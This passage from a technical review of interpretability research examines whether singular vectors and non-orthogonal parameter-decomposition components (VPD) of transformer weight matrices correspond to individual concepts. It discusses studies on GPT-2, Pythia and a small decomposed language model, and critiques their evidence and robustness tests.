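This decline in the singular values protects less against the mixing of concepts than it appears to. If the values fall tenfold over 64 components, neighbouring values differ by less than 4 per cent. By the formula for two overlapping concepts, an overlap of 0.1 between their reading directions would then turn the stronger component's writing direction by about 35 degrees. The spectrum alone therefore can't justify the labels of individual components. For the labels to be accurate, the concepts would have to be very nearly perpendicular, and there is some reason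 to expect this in attention heads.

### Why attention matrices may suit the SVD

An attention head uses its four weight matrices in pairs. The query and key matrices determine how strongly one token attends to another. For a token with residual stream $r$ and a candidate token with residual stream $s$, the attention score is

$$\ell(r,s) = r^\top \Omega\, s, \qquad \Omega = W_Q^\top W_K .$$

The value and output matrices are also multiplied together, and their product determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. In GPT-2 Small, both products are 768-by-768 matrices. Ignoring biases, each has rank at most 64 because the head has only 64 internal dimensions.

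Multiplying the matrices together removes the freedom that any two successive linear maps have, since changes to $W_Q$ and $W_K$ that cancel out leave $\Omega$ the same. Both sides of $\Omega$ also face the residual stream, with no nonlinear function in between, so the attention score is exactly a sum over components:

$$\ell(r,s) = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k^\top r)(v_k^\top s).$$

A component contributes only if both tokens match it. In an MLP, however, one side of each matrix connects to the neurons, and each neuron applies its nonlinear function to the sum of all components' contributions, so the effects of the input matrix's components are not additive. Each MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small also has up to 768 components, which must cover everything the layer does, while a head only has to represent the concepts that matter for its own attention.

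None of this guarantees that each component represents only one concept. Suppose $u$ is positive for singular verbs and negative for plural ones, and $v$ does the same for nouns. Their product is then positive for a singular verb with a singular noun, and also for a plural verb with a plural noun, because the two negatives cancel. One rank-one component therefore handles both matches. One could call this the single concept of number agreement, but a researcher who examined only singular sentences would see half of it.

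Many newer models rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. $\Omega$ then depends on the distance between the tokens, and its singular vectors may too.

Several studies have relied on the singular vectors of transformer weights. According to Franco and colleagues, *Talking Heads* (2024) found that heads in different layers pass information through low-rank subspaces given by their singular vectors. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies the SVD to the value–output matrices of the attention heads in CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and treats each component as a direction the head reads and a direction it writes. These studies assume that singular vectors match concepts, but until recently no one had worked out when they should.

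### Alignment in a small attention head

Franco and colleagues took the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, which stores many concepts in few dimensions, and added an attention head. Each token is a sum of concept directions. The network must reconstruct which concepts a token contains, and the head must attend to a token pair when the first token contains one chosen concept and the second contains another. Both the concept directions and $\Omega$ are learned, so one can compare them directly.

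Without an attention head, 20 concepts in ten dimensions form ten opposite pairs. With the head, $\Omega$ has a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors point along the two chosen concepts. Those concepts become perpendicular to all the others, which are packed into the remaining eight dimensions. In a larger run, with 100 concepts in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to recognise, every pair aligned with its own component.

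The order of events during training suggests how singular vectors come to align with concepts. In a run with four pairs, the first singular vector turned towards the most important concept by about step 1,500. The next followed at around step 4,000, and its concept then became perpendicular to the first. Turning singular vectors towards concepts improves attention, and moving concepts apart reduces reconstruction errors. Alignment persisted when Franco and colleagues varied the number of concepts, the size of the head, the context length and the random seed. It failed when concepts were so rare that the network was hardly ever trained on a pair.

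This is the best available argument for orthogonal components, because the perpendicular directions come from training and not only from the SVD. However, the experiment gives every pair a different target score, for instance 24, 21, 18 and 15, which helps the SVD separate them. If two perpendicular pairs had equal scores, the ideal matrix would have equal singular values for them, and the SVD could return mixtures of the two.

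### What the theorem requires

Franco and colleagues also prove a result for a head that has to recognise one pair, $x_1$ in the first token and $y_1$ in the second, with the concept directions held fixed. Let $X$ be the matrix whose columns are all the concept directions that can occur in the first token, and let $\Sigma_X = XX^\top$, with $\Sigma_Y$ defined likewise for the second. After training, $\Omega$ has rank one, and its singular vectors are proportional to

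$$\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Sigma_Y^{-1}y_1 .$$

If the concepts spread evenly over all directions, $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are multiples of the identity, and the singular vectors match the concepts exactly.

The proof uses the attention produced by a matrix of this form as the training target, and shows that training recovers the matrix. The form comes from a least-squares fit to the ideal rule, "score 1 if both concepts are present and 0 otherwise". A single matrix generally can't follow this rule exactly when there are more concepts than dimensions.

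A small case shows what happens when concepts are not evenly spread. Let the only two concepts be $x_1=(1,0)$ and $x_2=(0.6,0.8)$. Then

$$\Sigma_X = \begin{pmatrix}1.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_X^{-1}x_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ -0.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular vector is 37 degrees away from the concept it detects. It is exactly perpendicular to $x_2$, so the head can detect the first concept without interference from the second. It is the same vector as the adversarial mask that the pseudoinverse gave for these two directions. A singular vector can therefore detect a concept perfectly and still be the wrong direction for adding that concept to the activations. Multiplying it by $\Sigma_X$ recovers the concept's own direction, but this requires knowing how all the concepts are arranged.

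A second theorem bounds the error when the concepts are nearly evenly spread. It assumes that $\Sigma_X$ is a multiple of $I+E_X$ and that the spectral norm of $E_X$, the greatest length it can give a unit vector, is below 0.5. If the two tokens' concepts are equally uneven, the bound is informative only when this norm is below about 0.11. Franco and colleagues estimated the norm for GPT-2 Small, using sparse autoencoder directions as stand-ins for concepts, and found values between 10 and 55, so the theorem gives no guarantee for that model.

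They tested such values in the toy network instead, by stretching fixed concept directions along one random axis. The average cosine between concepts and singular vectors stayed above 0.75 over the range they tested. That is well above chance, but 0.75 still corresponds to an angle of 41 degrees. The score also compares each concept with its best-matching singular vector, so it would not drop if two concepts matched the same one.

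### More concept pairs than dimensions

The toy network can show concepts sharing a component because all the concepts are known. Franco and colleagues gave a head with five internal dimensions up to ten pairs to recognise. The most important pairs each kept their own component, while the least important ones shared the component with the smallest singular value. A head with ten dimensions and up to 20 pairs behaved the same way.

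The head cannot distinguish the pairs on the shared component. Suppose it should match $x_a$ with $y_a$ and $x_b$ with $y_b$. If both pairs use the same $u$ and $v$ with the same signs, the head also responds to $x_a$ with $y_b$. No other decomposition of $\Omega$ could remove this confusion, because the network itself no longer distinguishes the pairs. The confusion therefore differs from the rotated mixtures that the SVD can produce from concepts that a network keeps separate.

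### A test on GPT-2 and Pythia

In a real model, the concepts are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If each singular vector matches one concept and only a few relevant concepts are present, only a few terms in the sum for $\ell(r,s)$ should be large. Because attention depends on how scores compare, they subtracted the average score of the other tokens from the score of the attended token, then split the difference into its 64 terms.

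The test case was indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model must continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads involved. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, most of these heads began training with contributions scattered over many components and ended with a few large ones. One to four components were typically enough to reach the full score difference. Results for GPT-2 over 128 prompts were similar for most heads.

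Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values removed the effect, so a few dominant singular values can't explain it. In several heads, the largest contributions came from some of the smallest singular values. The strength of this control depends on the kind of rotation, which the paper does not specify. If the rotated vectors left the 64-dimensional space the head operates in, the result shows that the space matters but is weaker evidence about the individual directions inside it.

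Counting components can also exaggerate sparsity, because positive and negative terms cancel. For example, terms of 5, 4, −4 and −3 add up to 2. The first term alone exceeds that total, so the count is one, although all four terms are large. Franco and colleagues also measured sparsity using the sizes of all terms, which avoids this problem, and found the same trend.

In the real models, the test assigns no labels and includes no interventions. It also could not have revealed a second concept in a singular vector. The component for number agreement would produce one large term on a singular sentence and one on a plural sentence, just as a component with a single concept would. The test supports the claim that few components matter on any one input. A useful decomposition needs this property, but the property does not establish monosemanticity.

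### Separate functions within one head

Ahmad and colleagues assign functions to individual components. They split the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small by SVD and give each component a mask value between 0 and 1. For most matrices, a component with mask value $m$ receives a share $m$ of its input from the actual prompt and the rest from an altered prompt with a different answer. Training keeps the singular vectors fixed and adjusts the masks to make their values small while keeping the model's predictions close to the original.

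They ran this on indirect object identification and two other tasks. In one, the model has to choose the pronoun that comes next in sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't". In the other, it has to complete the final year of a time span so that it is later than the first year.

| Task | Components with masks near zero | Accuracy, masked / original | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
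| Indirect object | 91% | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Pronoun | 97% | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Later year | 95% | not reported | 0.33 |

Most components can therefore be removed for these tasks, although the loss in performance isn't always small. The low exact-match score for years is hard to interpret, since many years would be correct. The selected components preserved the predictions better than the strongest components did under the same approach. But training could only select from the singular vectors, so the results don't show that another basis would need more components. As Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, the method cannot find useful directions that lie between singular vectors.

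They then examined the heads with high mask values. Earlier work had described head 6 in layer 9 as a "name mover", which copies names to the end of the sentence. Its query–key matrix contains several distinguishable patterns. One component responds almost only to the first token of the text. Another gives names an average score of 3.5 and verbs such as "went" and "gave" −4.4. A third responds to names, usually more strongly at their first mention. So a head can be polysemantic while its components look much less so, as one would hope from an orthogonal split.

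The same analysis also showed concepts spread over several components. On the task with years, at least five components of one head each attended most to the first year's last two digits in over 80 per cent of prompts. One of them did so in 91 per cent of prompts but had a mask value of only 0.00003, so it was active on the year in the local sense but was hardly needed for the predictions.

Ahmad and colleagues mostly judged a component's function by which tokens scored highest on the task's prompts. The prompts follow fixed templates with little variety in content, so a component labelled "names against verbs" might respond to something else in program code or poetry. They checked that two of the patterns recur on another task, but did not test varied text. Even within the templates, the labels for names and verbs describe opposite signs of one component, and later computation may use these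 as one distinction or as two.

### Swapping the evidence for a pronoun

For the pronoun task, Ahmad and colleagues intervened on components as well as labelling them. They chose components of value–output matrices whose readings differ between prompts about men and women. One component that favours "she" and "her" has an average reading of −0.27 for men and 0.65 for women. In prompts about women, they replaced each chosen component's reading with its average for men, and vice versa. They repeated the test with the effect multiplied by factors of up to 20.

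| Prompt | Factor | Lead of correct pronoun, before | Lead after | Correct predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a man | 1 | 2.5 | −1.1 | 83.5% |
| About a woman | 1 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 4.7% |
| About a man | 2 | 2.5 | −3.8 | 100% |
| About a woman | 2 | 2.8 | −1.7 | 67% |
| About a woman | 5 | 2.8 | −9.9 | 100% |

At natural strength, the swap usually changes "he" to "she" but seldom changes "she" to "he". The paper's claim that the interventions flip predictions with perfect accuracy holds only when the components are amplified well outside their usual range. The natural-strength results are more informative, and they suggest that these components carry much of the evidence for "he" but that other parts of the model also support "she".

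The intervention adds its change to the residual stream after the last layer, where only a normalisation step and the unembedding matrix remain. Its effect on the scores therefore follows almost directly from the vocabulary projection of the writing directions. The intervention confirms that the components write pronoun information strongly enough to affect the scores, which the projection alone cannot show. It doesn't test how other layers use the components. Because every prompt asks for a pronoun, it would also miss a second concept that a component handles in other text.

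### Detectors and effectors in MLPs

In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (ICML 2026), Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak argue for using the SVD on MLPs, where the arguments about attention heads don't apply. They describe each rank-one component of an MLP matrix as pairing a detector, the singular vector that responds to an input pattern, with an effector, the vector that the component writes. They also give a method for estimating how much each component directly contributes to a prediction.

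In experiments on the GPT-2 family, the SVD identified the dominant components orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a second network to explain the first, such as sparse autoencoders. Computing an SVD requires no training and no text, which is a practical advantage. The paper also stresses that the components stay faithful to the original weights, whereas a trained substitute only approximates the model.

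The SVD is fast and exact, but splitting a matrix into its columns is faster and equally exact, so neither property is a reason to prefer the SVD. Measuring how much each component contributes to a prediction helps to decide which components to examine, but a component that mixes two concepts can contribute as much as one that holds a single concept. To detect the mixture, one would have to compare what the component does on inputs that contain each concept alone.

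### The bottom of the spectrum

Many analyses start with the largest singular values. The 2022 labelling, for example, covered the top 30 of the 768 components in an MLP matrix of GPT-2 Small. *Small Singular Values Matter* (NeurIPS 2025) compares the singular values of trained weight matrices with those that random matrix theory predicts for random matrices, and treats deviations as signs of learning. The largest singular values deviate, as expected, but so do the smallest, so an analysis that covers only the largest may miss some of what the model learned.

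The singular vectors of these deviating values overlap considerably with the directions in which the model's activations vary. Zeroing the deviating values increased the model's prediction error far more than removing values from the middle of the spectrum. After fine-tuning on a specific task, the smallest tenth of the singular values could be the third most influential part of the spectrum.

A small singular value can matter because a component's output also depends on its input. If $C$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the inputs, the average squared length of component $i$'s output is

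$$\sigma_i^2\; v_i^\top C\, v_i .$$

A component with singular value 0.5 and a typical reading of 20 writes a vector of length 10, twice as long as a component with singular value 5 and a typical reading of 1. The Eckart–Young theorem does not account for the size of the readings.

The theorem by Franco and colleagues suggests why training might produce such components. If a concept shares its direction with many others, $\Sigma_X^{-1}$ shrinks the corresponding singular vector before normalization to unit length, so the head can detect the concept with a small singular value. This would fit their observation that some of the largest contributions to attention in Pythia come from small singular values, although they did not test this explanation.

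*Small Singular Values Matter* removes components in whole groups and does not link them to concepts. Its experiments show that the top components of a matrix leave out something the model needs, but not how many concepts the omitted components hold. That number is worth checking because the surplus concepts in the toy attention head shared the smallest singular value. If the same happens in larger heads, analyses of only the top components skip the ones most likely to hold several concepts.

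## A language model split into non-orthogonal components

In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues, led by researchers at the company Goodfire, published a decomposition of a whole language model into components that, unlike singular vectors, need not be perpendicular. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), trains rank-one components to add up to the weight matrices while ensuring that as few as possible are needed for each token. It builds on *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), which had worked on toy networks with known mechanisms.

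### Masks chosen to do damage

Like SPD, VPD scales each component by a random mask $m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$, which lies between the component's estimated importance $g_c$ and 1. VPD adds a second test, in which an optimiser chooses the numbers $r_c$ to make the error in the model's output as large as possible. The optimiser computes how the error would change with each $r_c$, moves every $r_c$ a little in the direction that increases the error, clips the results to between 0 and 1, and repeats. It cannot change the mask of a component with an importance of 1, because that mask is 1 whatever $r_c$ is.

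Random masks can miss serious faults. Suppose 400 components labelled unimportant each change a token's score by 0.05, half upwards and half downwards. With all of them present, the changes cancel. Random masks typically shift the score by about 0.3, which may not matter, but an adversary that keeps the 200 positive contributions and removes the 200 negative ones shifts it by 10.

When Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random masks alone, they saw faults on this scale, and the adversary could find masks that made the output worse than chance. VPD weights the random and adversarial tests equally, because random masks keep training from stalling early and from neglecting the average case. To save computation, the adversary takes only three steps per training step and continues from its previous masks.

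VPD also replaces SPD's importance networks, one for each component, with a single transformer that receives the inputs to all the weight matrices at all positions in the text and estimates every importance at once. The transformer's stated dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model it helps decompose.

Each matrix also has a remainder, the difference between the matrix and the sum of its components. The remainder always has an importance of zero, so the adversary may remove or keep it. A separate penalty keeps the remainder small.

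### Components that memorise inputs

In its extreme form, the expert-network loophole that Braun and colleagues described is a lookup table with one component for every training text. Each component is built to give the right output on its own text and is marked unimportant everywhere else. One could construct these components without looking inside the network.

A milder version is easier to calculate. Suppose a mechanism copies a point in a plane, which takes two components, and the inputs point in twelve directions $d_1,\dots,d_{12}$, spaced 15 degrees apart. A decomposition could cheat by using twelve components $d_md_m^\top$ and declaring only the matching one important on each input. That component alone returns the input correctly, so the count falls from two needed components to one. But

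$$\sum_{m=1}^{12} d_md_m^\top = 6\,I ,$$

and the remainder has to be $-5\,I$ for the total to be right. If the adversary keeps all twelve components and removes the remainder, the output is six times too long. Random masks expose this case too, with a typical error of about 1.6 times the length of the correct output. The adversary matters more when the damage comes from many small contributions, as with the 400 components.

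This kind of robustness also lets researchers combine explanations of single texts. Suppose one text needs the set of components $S_1$ and another needs $S_2$. A researcher who wants to explain both would like the model with $S_1$ and $S_2$ together to give the right output on each. For the first text, the extra components in $S_2$ are unimportant components that happen to be switched on, a case the masks should cover.

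### Ten thousand live components

The model has 67 million parameters, four layers and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on part of the Pile, a large text collection, and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the embedding or unembedding. They started with 38,912 components, of which 9,972 stayed alive, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. A token position needs 205 of these on average, or 8 to 9 per matrix.

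The quality of the reconstruction depends on what one removes:

| What remains of the 24 matrices | Prediction loss | Share of training after which the original reached this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, without the remainders | 2.72 | 82% |
| Components scaled by random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
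| Only components with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With all its components, the decomposed model performs almost as well as the original. With only the 205 that a token supposedly needs, it performs noticeably worse, about as well as the original did after an eighth of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues could easily have improved this result by training for it directly, but they argue that this would prove little, since a lookup table would also score well.

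VPD can give a matrix more components than it has dimensions, but on average it kept fewer. An SVD of the 24 matrices would return up to 18,432 components, nearly twice the number that stayed alive in VPD. The second layer has 848 live components across its six matrices. The query matrix has 15, the key matrix 48, the value matrix 226 and the output matrix 97, which leaves 462 for the two MLP matrices, so none of the six is overcomplete. In that layer, VPD differs from the SVD because its components don't have to be orthogonal and because it selects them for how rarely the model needs them. The first and fourth layers have 3,709 and 3,472 live components, so some of their MLP matrices may well have more than 768 each.

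### Coherent examples and mixed components

Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection to measure whether a component responds to one kind of input. They gave a language model several texts on which the component is active and one on which it isn't, and the model had to pick out the odd one. Guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time. The task should be easier if the active texts have something in common.

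When Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importances below 0.1, VPD's components scored about as well as the units of transcoders, which are networks that imitate an MLP using a much wider layer with only a few units active on any token. Without this threshold, the components scored much lower. Ignoring the small importances is defensible because it raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. But the scores then reflect only the components' stronger uses, and a component may also have weak uses that don't fit its main theme.

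Intruder detection can also miss a rare second purpose. A 20 per cent chance level implies four active texts and one intruder. If a component serves one purpose 90 per cent of the time and an unrelated one otherwise, all four active texts will reflect the main purpose in about 66 per cent of trials, so the component would look monosemantic in most trials.

The two-sided components in some VPD decompositions are also direct evidence of mixing. Each seemed to serve two unrelated computations, depending on the sign of its reading. These components helped to motivate the frequency penalty, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't report how many remained after they added it.

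The labels of the published decomposition suggest that some components hold several concepts. A language model wrote a short label for each of the 10,000 most frequently used components, based on 30 examples, and was told that opposite signs might indicate two distinct roles. One value component in the second layer "distinguishes function words (positive) and content words (negative)". The label is not enough to determine whether the component holds one distinction or two concepts. The component is among the five most closely aligned value components for each of the layer's six heads, by one measure of alignment taken on text with punctuation and similar tokens. An output component in the same layer is labeled as lacking a clear pattern.

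Another mixed component lies on a pathway that Bushnaq and colleagues traced by hand. It helps carry the information that a princess is female. It is active on women's names and text about women, but also in a range of other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones. The frequency penalty therefore left some polysemanticity, even in components that matter for a simple prediction.

### Extra capacity and feature splitting

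Sparse dictionaries suffer from feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary tends to replace a broad direction with several narrower ones, each for a more specific context. The number of "concepts" therefore depends on the size of the dictionary, and an analyst can't tell which number describes the network.

Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of components. The number of live components stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and the loss and the number of components per token stayed roughly the same. They report the same stability in every other model they decomposed, including toy networks. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all of their units, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000.

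The count of 6,500 to 7,000 seems inconsistent with the 9,972 live components of the main decomposition, which is one of the four runs. The capacity experiment counts a component as alive if it is active at least once per million tokens. Since importances never exceed 1, any component with an average importance above one in a million should also pass that test. The experiment may have covered only the MLP matrices, which transcoders replace, or ignored very small importances. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between the four runs if they all used the same rule.

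A stable count is good evidence against splitting but provides little evidence about merging. If a component holds two concepts, the larger runs may have left them together despite having ample capacity to separate them. A shortage of capacity does not limit the number of components.

A geometric comparison gives weaker support. For each component in a small run, Bushnaq and colleagues counted the components in a large run whose writing direction had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with its own. Among per-layer transcoders, 57 per cent of units had more than one match, compared with 2.7 per cent of VPD components. However, the components without multiple matches include those with no match at all, which other results suggest are common.

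Those results come from repeating the decomposition with different random starting points. The table gives the average cosine between a component and its closest counterpart in another run:

| Method | What is compared | Average best cosine |
|---|---|---|
| VPD | Writing directions | 0.48 |
| VPD | Reading directions | 0.52 |
| VPD | Whole rank-one components | 0.28 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on each layer's output | Units | 0.81 |
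| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the model's final output | Units | 0.44 |

A cosine of 0.48 corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees. This is much higher than the 0.13 for untrained components, but too low for the two components to be the same. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. They suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions and no single correct one. If so, a component's label applies to one valid way of dividing the weights, and a different run could divide the same computation differently.

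### Attention components that span heads

The studies of singular vectors in attention analysed each head separately, because each head has its own query–key product. VPD decomposes the query matrix of a whole layer at once, so one component can act in several heads. Write $u_{c,h}$ for the part of component $c$'s writing direction that belongs to head $h$. The attention score for a token with residual stream $r$ and a candidate token with residual stream $s$ is then

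$$\ell_h(r,s) = \sum_{c,c'} (v_c^\top r)\,\big(u_{c,h}^\top R\,u_{c',h}\big)\,(v_{c'}^\top s),$$

where $c$ runs over query components, $c'$ over key components, and the rotation $R$ depends on the distance between the tokens. The second layer has 15 live query components and 48 live key components, so at most 720 pairs describe how all six of its heads distribute their attention.

None of these query and key components is confined to one head. This alone proves little, since the method doesn't tie components to heads. An ablation gives better evidence. One query component and one key component interact most strongly at short distances, in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed this query component, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query component made no distinguishable difference.

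The model needs this query component on 96.7 per cent of tokens and its partner on 99.8 per cent. The same query component also pairs with a key component for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, which directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. It therefore takes part in at least two behaviours, distinguished by the key component. One commenter on Bushnaq and colleagues' forum post announcing VPD noted that the method would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if all of them were in use on every token. Concepts that always occur together present the same difficulty.

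Another query component has a large reading on most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but it usually becomes important only after words such as "it" and "there". This is because a query has an effect only if a matching key is present. One matching key component responds to "it", and another responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". The concept "it is" therefore involves two overlapping pairs of components. Bushnaq and colleagues can't say whether a larger model would separate these pairs.

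### Six components or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues also looked for the components behind single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of components that preserves this prediction, once with the adversary and once without it.

| | Found without the adversary | Found with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Components in the set | 6 | 150 |
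| Probability of "her", other components removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Probability of "her", random masks | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Probability of "her", adversarial masks | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Four of the six components carry the information that "princess" is female to the next word, and the other two respond to the verb and suggest that a pronoun will follow. The same six also predict "her" for "The lady lost". But the set leaves out the parts of the model that suppress competing predictions, and the prediction fails when other components return in an unfavourable combination. Tests with random masks did not reveal this failure. In the forum post, Bushnaq and colleagues say the result casts some doubt on subnetworks that other researchers have found without adversarial tests.

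The larger sets show that the model can spread a concept across many components. For the text "< u , v", where the model has to close the bracket, the adversarial search kept 158 components, most of them apparently specialised in closing brackets and similar marks. In the second layer alone, three value components respond mainly to angle brackets and others to wider classes of opening marks. Removing two MLP components lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046 and raised that of other closing marks, so the model retained the information that a mark was open but lost which kind it was. These two components therefore seem specific to angle brackets, while dozens of others handle related or broader concepts.

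### Editing emoticons by hand

A network need not use a feature that words describe well, as Shi and colleagues point out, so changing a component and observing the result supports a stronger claim than finding coherent examples. Bushnaq and colleagues found six components in the third layer's MLP output matrix that are active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly active on colons elsewhere. They changed one of the six by replacing its writing direction with a direction that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

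This tests the reading direction in the local sense. The edited component writes its new direction whenever its reading is large, including on tokens where the original component was unimportant. If the reading direction also responded to an unrelated concept, the edit would add a stray "o" where that concept appeared.

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained small low-rank changes to the same matrix to do the same job with few side effects. A change trained on ten examples disturbed nearby tokens less than the manual edit did, but disturbed the rest of the text more. A change trained on 947 examples disturbed both less. The manual edit needed no training, although finding the component did. They call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated components.

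*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon case study that also used this decomposition, reports that fine-tuning improved immediately after a switch to a single component whose label mentioned only German. This is mild further evidence that some labels identify something useful. Since the experiment reused the published components, it doesn't show whether a new run of the decomposition would produce a similar component.

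### Comparison with transcoders

In their main comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs of the model with sparse versions. VPD increased the loss less than transcoders did for a given number of active units, and this held for three ways of counting them. But VPD is trained to preserve the model's final output, while transcoders are usually trained to reproduce the output of each MLP.

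They therefore trained transcoders on the final output too, in three ways. In the first, each transcoder received inputs that already contained the errors of earlier ones. In the second, each received the original model's activations. In the third, they replaced only one MLP at a time. The table shows the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders. The last column is for a different arrangement from the one used in training.

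| Method | Evaluated as trained | Evaluated differently |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained one at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD's advantage disappears when the transcoders run under the conditions they were trained for, though VPD remains more stable. A transcoder that has learned to compensate for the errors of earlier transcoders does badly when those errors are absent, which suggests that it has learned something other than the MLP's own function. VPD can't compensate as easily because it can only switch parts of the existing weights on and off.

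The VPD figures are puzzling because keeping only the important components in all 24 matrices raised the loss by 0.23, and one would expect a smaller increase when only MLP matrices are affected. Bushnaq and colleagues don't explain the difference.

### How much robustness to require

VPD's components are robust only to a fairly weak adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the output distribution moved from the original model's as the adversary took more steps:

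| Steps by the adversary | Divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Random masks give a divergence of about 0.24. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in the vocabulary would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the masked model is assigning high probability to wrong tokens. Some combinations of "unimportant" components clearly matter a lot.

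Too strict a test of robustness would reject decompositions that most people would accept. In a network that computes in superposition, every idle circuit adds a little interference to the output. These contributions have no common pattern, so they largely cancel. An adversary that can choose masks for a single input will keep the contributions of one sign and remove the others, as in the example with 400 components. Under such a test, every idle circuit would count as important on every input.

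Bushnaq and colleagues respond by making the adversary use the same masks for many inputs. If the sign of each of the 400 contributions varies at random from input to input, a mask tuned to one input shifts the score by 10 on that input but has no systematic effect on others. When 100 inputs share one mask, the largest average shift is then only about 0.8. A real fault, in which the same components push the score in the same direction on every input, would still shift it by the full 10.

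The figures in the table come from masks shared across 128 texts, so interference on single inputs can't fully explain them. Interference may still contribute, because the adversary can adjust at least 38,912 numbers against about 65,000 tokens. Nobody has worked out how much of the divergence comes from bad components and how much from harmless interference. Bushnaq and colleagues believe a much more robust decomposition is possible.

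They have no general answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest that a decomposition is good enough in practice if it withstands the removals someone would actually make, on the inputs that person cares about. For instance, someone who deletes components used for biology would want the model's other abilities to survive. This standard is sensible for editing but less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether two concepts are separate in the network, since the answer would depend on what the researcher planned to do with the components.

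### Simplicity and scale

The adversary tests whether unimportant components are really unimportant, but not whether important ones are simple. For simplicity, VPD relies on the rank limit and the frequency penalty, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a principled, general measure of how simple a component is. Both criteria concern the weights that an input needs, whereas we would like a short description of the computation. That description may be long even when an input needs only a few rank-one components, because they can interact in complicated ways once their outputs reach the same neurons.

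An early measurement gives some hope that they mostly don't. Bushnaq and colleagues took pairs of components in the MLP input matrices and multiplied the overlap of the two components' weights on the neurons by how strongly the components were active together. Many of the large values involved components that their clustering had already grouped, or a few components that interact with almost everything. Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure crude, and it doesn't show whether an interaction affects the output.

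The announcement, narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), describes parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". The paper is more cautious and predicts that larger models will need better adversaries and better importance estimates. Compute is another obstacle. Decomposing the 67-million-parameter model took 400,000 training steps on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of what the model was trained on, and each step required running the model several times, as well as the much larger importance network.
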